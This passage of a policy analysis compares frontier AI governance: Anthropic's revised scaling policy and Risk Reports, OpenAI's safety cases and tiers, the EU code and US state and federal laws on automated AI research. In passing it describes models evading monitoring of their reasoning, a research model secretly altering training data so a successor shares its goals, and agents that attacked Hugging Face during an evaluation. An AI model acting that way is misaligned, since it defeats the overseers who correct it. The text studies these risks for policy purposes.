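If Anthropic thinks that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this justification plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, not just the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These requirements are useful obstacles, but everyone who approves the report is part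 of the company's own governance.

GovAI welcomes the reports because they cover internal models and give Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. No other frontier company explained its reasons in a structured way when version 3 appeared. GovAI doubts that admitting high risk in a report would have the same effect as pausing. Governments would probably notice if a company stopped work and gave up money to show that it took the danger seriously, but they could much more easily ignore a paragraph in a long document.

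Even a well-written public case may appear after the model it covers is already in use. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Even with the 14-day wait it announced in November, a model could spend about two weeks improving its successors before outsiders read anything about it.

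Outside checks take even longer. METR's November review of one Risk Report's section on automated research appeared 16 weeks after the date its conclusions covered. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the review covered models that Anthropic had already surpassed.

Anthropic does at least change its stated level of risk in response to events. It raised its estimate for misalignment in September, which a company that wanted only to reassure people would have had little reason to do.

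### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the company has redacted so much of it that a public reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

The rules for the review itself are good. Reviewers must understand how tests of AI can mislead, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. Their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on work for companies like it. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They may publish their criticisms, including of how Anthropic behaved during the review, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

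The narrow trigger for external review is much harder to defend. It seems to be based on the idea that anyone can check Anthropic's evidence if the company publishes nearly all of it. But Anthropic had removed only five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, and METR still learned about a faulty experiment that no public reader could have discovered. Being able to question the company mattered more than seeing the missing text. GovAI concludes that, outside these narrow conditions, Anthropic will effectively be reviewing its own work.

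Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the writing of version 3, partly concedes the point and would ideally set the trigger lower. He defends a late commitment by arguing that outside review is both important and experimental, and that Anthropic might otherwise have to rely on an unsuitable reviewer for lack of a better one. Meanwhile, Anthropic has voluntarily sought reviews, including METR's.

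The November announcement revealed another problem with the trigger for outside review, which depends on Anthropic concluding that a model has crossed the threshold. The announcement was about the company's overall pace and future models, so on a literal reading Anthropic had crossed the threshold but didn't have to get outside review for any model. That can hardly be the rule's purpose, and Anthropic could fix the problem by applying the rule to every report it publishes after a crossing.

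### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's promise to delay until it can make the strong argument applies only while it is clearly ahead. Its promise to match its competitors' safety applies only if every competitor at its level can make a strong argument.

Both promises depend on facts that companies keep from each other. Anthropic would need to know what its rivals are training to tell whether it is well ahead. It would also need good evidence about every rival to tell whether they are all safe, and one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If four competitors each had an independent 70% chance of making a strong case, the chance that all four would do so would be 24%.

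Anthropic also makes a weaker promise that it could apply more often. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. This gives competitors some power to raise Anthropic's standards by inventing cheap, effective safeguards. It doesn't help with expensive ones, which the strongest security is likely to require.

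By its second version, the earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. GovAI therefore regards the old commitments as conditional in principle. It thinks the main change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards, which it strengthens if others do the same or if it has a clear lead, instead of starting from strong ones that it could relax if others were careless.

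The new starting point matters because evidence about competitors is usually poor. Uncertainty about what others are doing now leaves Anthropic with the weaker safeguards, whereas under the old rule it kept the strong ones. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but this is a statement of intent.

### Safety cases before training continues

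In September 2026, OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a developer should have a safety case before it continues frontier training. That summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face from inside an evaluation. OpenAI would use the safety case to decide whether to continue training, while Anthropic's reports mostly describe models that the company is already using.

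OpenAI's timing is better suited to the danger because it covers the period of training that Google's rules largely exempt. A safety case written after that period comes too late to prevent harm during it.

But the earlier case is also harder to write, because it has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer can't test the finished model's goals or point to weeks of safe public use, but it can describe its monitoring and restrictions, show that they work on the current model, and estimate how much more capable the next one will be. If that estimate is wrong, the case may fail even if the rest of it is sound. A developer could limit the damage by dividing training into stages and renewing the case at each one.

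By mid-November, OpenAI did not appear to have added the proposal to its Preparedness Framework, so it had no published rule about what such a case must prove or who could reject it. A case kept inside the company would still be useful to its staff, but it would do much less for outsiders, whose exposure to the risk is the reason to make the case public.

### Whether anyone can make a strong case in time

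Karnofsky doubts that a company can responsibly promise in advance to make a strong case. Nobody knows how dangerous misalignment in superhuman AI would be or how to prevent it. Some of the problems may appear only in very advanced systems, when little time remains to study them. Much of the research is exploratory, and although AI may eventually greatly speed it up, a company can't schedule discoveries.

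One could reply that this is the best reason to demand the case, because a developer shouldn't build a system that nobody can convincingly argue is safe. Karnofsky answers, as Anthropic's policy does, that one developer refusing alone may not make the world safer. He also expects a long period in which the evidence can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic had already experienced this with biological weapons. It strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

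Karnofsky adds that the old rules made honest assessment harder. A finding that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause alone, so there was great pressure to find that it hadn't. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't believe it led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. He has an interest in defending a policy he led, but what he admits here is unflattering to his employer.

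GovAI reached a similar view after an initially negative reaction. It considers three options Anthropic had: keeping its promise to pause and falling behind, keeping the promise and then using the exception, or openly dropping it and offering more transparency. GovAI prefers the third because it thinks being honest about a constraint is better than leaving a promise in place that nobody will follow. But it also expects the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and thinks a company with this view of competition should push harder for regulation.

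These reasons justify dropping an unconditional promise to pause, but not the requirement to write the case. Anthropic wrote one for Opus 4.6 when it believed it didn't have to, and METR broadly accepted the conclusion. The company could promise to publish such a case before each major increase in what its models may do unsupervised, even if it has to conclude that it can't show the model is safe. That would take staff time and cause some embarrassment, but it wouldn't give anyone else the lead.

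### Evidence that AI helped to produce

The objection about tainted evidence gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence past the threshold, where AI might be good at deception and also do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment.

The case can draw on several kinds of evidence. People can check samples of the work, older models can examine newer ones, outside groups can run their own tests, and researchers can study what happens inside the model. Any one of these checks may fail, but they are less likely to fail together to the extent that they are independent. If the same model wrote the software behind all of them, one flaw could affect every result. An older Claude model may also share blind spots with a newer one, because the same company trained both in similar ways.

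No developer can remove this doubt completely, but it could make the doubt easier to judge by saying which parts of its evidence AI produced and which of those a person checked. The check on power-seeking in training tasks came close to this. Anthropic published the instructions it gave Opus 4.5 and the highest score, and it told METR privately that the check had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had looked at those. With these details, a reader can decide how much to trust the result, which would be impossible if Anthropic had reported only that its training was safe.

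### Whether a conditional promise binds

Critics of version 3 object that Anthropic can rewrite any promise before keeping it becomes difficult. Some had understood the old policy as a firm commitment to pause, and say employees had described it to them that way. GovAI thinks that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, and that some people now trust the new promises less as a result.

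Karnofsky replies that the policy was never easy to change. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. He also thinks that company policies work mostly through embarrassment. Staff know that the leadership has publicly announced a goal, so anyone who gets in the way has to explain why. He thinks this pressure led Anthropic to build strong protection against people who try to trick its models into giving weapons advice, and that it didn't depend on a threat to stop training.

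The example is fair, but the company could achieve that protection without falling behind its rivals. Misalignment could require it to fall behind, and avoiding embarrassment is a weak reason to give up a lead. The company also dropped its promise to pause despite a year of internal resistance. Anthropic's conditional promises are therefore most useful as a public standard that others can hold it to. They would bind it more tightly if someone outside the company decided whether the conditions applied.

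## What laws and international statements say about automated AI research

None of the main public rules on the most advanced AI models uses automated AI research as a threshold that triggers duties of its own. The European Union's code of practice names it as something a developer should consider. The laws of California, New York and Illinois don't mention it, but if a developer sets its own threshold, these laws can make that threshold partly enforceable.

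| Rules | Automated AI research | Who sets and judges thresholds | What the public sees | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Named as a possible source of risk | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | A summary of the developer's framework | Underlying rules apply from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Not named | The developer | The framework, and a report on each released model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
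| New York RAISE Act | Not named | The developer | The same as in California | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not named | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | The same, plus redacted audit reports | In force from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, whose effects could spread across the European market. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as one unless its developer shows otherwise. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out a way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and developers may comply by other means, according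 to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it.

The Code lists 14 model capabilities that might be sources of systemic risk. They include "capabilities to automate AI research and development" and, in a separate entry, the ability to self-replicate or self-improve. The four risks that every signatory must examine are weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. AI research is included there only as a possible cause of loss of control, which may happen when a model creates or improves AI on its own.

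A signatory therefore has to analyse loss of control for each of its covered models, whether or not the model is good at research. It writes scenarios, tests the model and sets tiers of risk. It also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model in a higher tier than its current ones. A developer could set one of those tiers at the full automation of AI research, and the tier would then work much like the company thresholds, but the lists don't require this.

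The Code addresses AI models that disobey during research much better than those that obey. If a model triples the pace of a company's research but does exactly what it is told, people can still direct it and shut it down, so they haven't lost control. The developer must also look for risks beyond the four the Code specifies, and the Code's examples include concentration of power. But a systemic risk has to affect the European market significantly and be able to spread through the businesses that use the model. A developer could argue that a model used only by its own researchers in San Francisco meets neither condition.

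Some less prominent provisions may be more useful. A signatory must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate, and one example of such grounds is a material change in how it develops models. The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude "leads" looks like such a change. But the example applies only if the developer can foresee that the change will make the risk from one of its models unacceptable.

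The Code also counts AI models among "insider threats", alongside industrial spies and disgruntled employees. This label fits research agents well. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that such agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

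### Three American state laws

California's governor signed SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

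The full text of *California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research is not one of the three, and a year in which AI improved twice as fast as usual would not count as an incident, although it might lead to one.

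A developer must report a loss of control to the state if it causes death or injury. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If a research model secretly altered training data so that its successor would share its goals, without injuring anyone, this second rule would probably be the only one to apply, and the developer would first have to discover the deception.

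The law also requires a large developer's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews safeguards before using a model extensively. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others, so a company could use an unreleased model for AI research for a year without this law requiring it to tell the public that the model existed.

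SB 53 affects AI research thresholds mainly by turning company promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework that defines its thresholds, and must comply with it. If the framework included an AI research threshold, ignoring it would break the law. However, the developer chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could delete its lower research threshold, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and stay within the law by explaining why.

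New York's law is almost the same. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's definitions of catastrophic risk, frontier model and large developer in place of the original ones (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must approve any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, and can share the summaries with other parts of government. From 2028, the office will also recommend changes to the law each year, so it could propose adding AI research if it saw reason to in the summaries.

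Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the most significant difference from the other two states. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. That version also requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

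If a company's framework included an AI research threshold, an auditor in Illinois would have to check whether the company had followed its own procedure for judging that threshold. Anthropic's policy guarantees less, since it requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. But the audit concerns compliance, so the auditor wouldn't have to decide whether the threshold was set at a sensible level. The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are also small for companies that spend billions on computing.

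### How OpenAI turned the duties into a framework

OpenAI responded to the California and European rules with a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is the company's legally required framework in California and the public summary of its European one. OpenAI's levels for AI self-improvement are in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which continues as the company's own approach and may go beyond what the law requires.

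The European Code requires signatories to examine the risk of loss of control and mentions self-improvement as a possible cause. OpenAI also includes self-improvement in its own definition of the risk, and then sets three tiers.

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below the level of expert humans | Deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
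| 2 | Has roughly the impact of an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out its evading human control |

No tier mentions AI research or the pace of progress, so none matches the Preparedness Framework's acceleration condition, progress at five times the 2024 pace. The tiers also seem to require both skill and stealth, since OpenAI joins alternatives with a capitalised "OR" in its top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons but not in the top tier here. An honest model that outperformed every human researcher would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework but might not reach Tier 3.

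Coverage of internal use is also thin. California's law requires an account of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its process to released models and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". For internal use, it therefore covers only the risk that the law gives as an example, and only in some cases.

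OpenAI makes the decisions itself, as it does under the Preparedness Framework. If the remaining risk is too high, it won't deploy the model without more safeguards. Its legal team oversees changes to the document, and board committees see the important changes. OpenAI publishes its assessments in system cards when it launches a model, so people can't learn from them about a model it keeps for research.

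OpenAI is not solely to blame for this. Once a framework's promises become enforceable, a careful lawyer will advise any company to make fewer of them, and the company can put the more ambitious ones in a voluntary document. California law still offers some check on that document, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and quietly falling short of a voluntary threshold is much harder to prosecute than breaching a mandatory framework.

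### Red lines and letters

The best-known international text that deals directly with AI improving AI is a 2024 statement from Beijing. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines there at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks. The workshop's minimum safeguards build on the red line about autonomous replication or improvement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) summarises this red line as a rule that AI should not be "able to" improve itself or other AI unless people explicitly approve and help.

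Taken literally, "able to" means that a model that could do all of a company's research unaided would cross the red line, even if its developer never let it try. On a looser reading, the developer only has to keep a person in charge of approving changes, which most companies could say they already do. The red line is not binding, and it doesn't specify who judges whether a model has crossed it or require developers to publish anything.

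The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from 2026, ask for tools to pace automated AI development. They are concerned about speed, which a rule requiring human approval controls only indirectly, because people can approve changes quickly. A government can't enforce a limit on the speed of development until someone can measure it, and AI companies still struggle to do that.

### Bills in Congress

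American federal proposals have been much more drastic than the state laws. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported a September plan from two progressive legislators to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House bill, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would bar developers from training or modifying any system above 10^25 operations until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The permanent ban would cover AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity, and the bill would also restrict systems that could help create such AI. This restriction is close to an AI research threshold, since a model that can replace a research team could help create a more capable one. Reckless violations could bring up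 to 20 years in prison.

Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, aimed even more directly at the feedback loop. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, again with criminal penalties. The bill's reach would depend heavily on how it defined self-improving AI. A definition covering only AI that improves itself with no human involvement might apply to nobody, but a broad one would outlaw what leading companies do every day, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

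Neither version of the superintelligence ban had left committee when The Standard wrote about them, and both will lapse if they haven't passed by the end of the current Congress in January 2027. Their supporters will have a much better chance in the next Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a special committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research in particular. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel because it would take over part of their jurisdiction, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. President Trump's administration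 also opposes mandatory licensing of new models, and he can veto any bill Congress passes.

### Why legislators chose compute, revenue and harm

California's SB 53 requires a state department to review each year which models and developers the law covers. Under the criteria for that review, developers should, if possible, know before training whether the law will apply to them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

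Computing power and revenue meet those standards fairly well. A developer plans its training run in advance, and accountants check its revenue. An AI research threshold does badly on all three. Nobody knows before training whether a model will be able to replace a research team, it is hard to work out whether progress has doubled, and outsiders can't check the answer without the company's private records.

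Defining a threshold by harm also appeals to legislators because courts have long experience deciding whether someone caused a death or destroyed property, and few voters would object to preventing either. A legislator who sets the threshold at 50 casualties doesn't have to take a position on whether feedback loops in AI research will fade.

These choices leave a gap, because the companies most devoted to a feedback loop can have the fewest duties. Suppose a company spends $2 billion of its investors' money on chips, sells nothing, and uses its models only for AI research. It has no revenue, so unless it belongs to a larger group, it isn't a "large" developer in any of the three states. It must report critical incidents and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a framework or thresholds, and it doesn't have to give the state summaries of its internal use.

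### Whether to write the threshold into law

Lawmakers could close that gap by applying the framework duties to every company above the compute line, whatever its revenue. Adding an AI research threshold is a bigger step, and there is a strong case for waiting. If California had copied Anthropic's definition in October 2024, its law would have used an entry-level researcher as the test, which Anthropic abandoned 16 months later. An acceleration condition would be worse in court, because a prosecutor would have to prove how fast a company would have advanced without AI, and people who have studied the same records disagree about that. With prison sentences attached, this uncertainty would be unfair to the accused, and companies would have a strong reason not to measure their own progress.

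The case for legislating is that developers now decide nearly everything. Each one picks its own threshold, judges whether it has crossed that threshold, and can rewrite it. A developer's promises may also lapse if a competitor is careless, as Anthropic's do. A law would bind every competitor within its jurisdiction, so developers would have less excuse to drop their promises, though they could still point to a Chinese company with no American business, which the law wouldn't cover.

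Whether the public even learns that a company has crossed a threshold depends on luck. None of the state laws clearly required Anthropic to announce its crossing in November, because it concerned the company's overall pace rather than a particular release. The news appeared in a prospectus, which a company has to write only if it is selling shares.

A reporting requirement would fix much of this without settling where the threshold belongs. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement comes from AI's own ideas. Large developers already have to send California a summary of internal risks every quarter. Legislators could add these three figures to that summary and require a public version that leaves out exact amounts of computing power if they would help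 competitors.

If lawmakers also want a trigger, they would do better to base it on what AI is allowed to do than on how fast research is going. For example, a developer might have to submit a safety assessment before letting an AI agent change its next model's training code without a person's approval. Illinois' auditors could check that from access records, without having to estimate how the company would have done without AI. Engineers could evade the rule by approving every change without reading it, so the auditors would also need comprehension audits like those Bodkin and colleagues propose.
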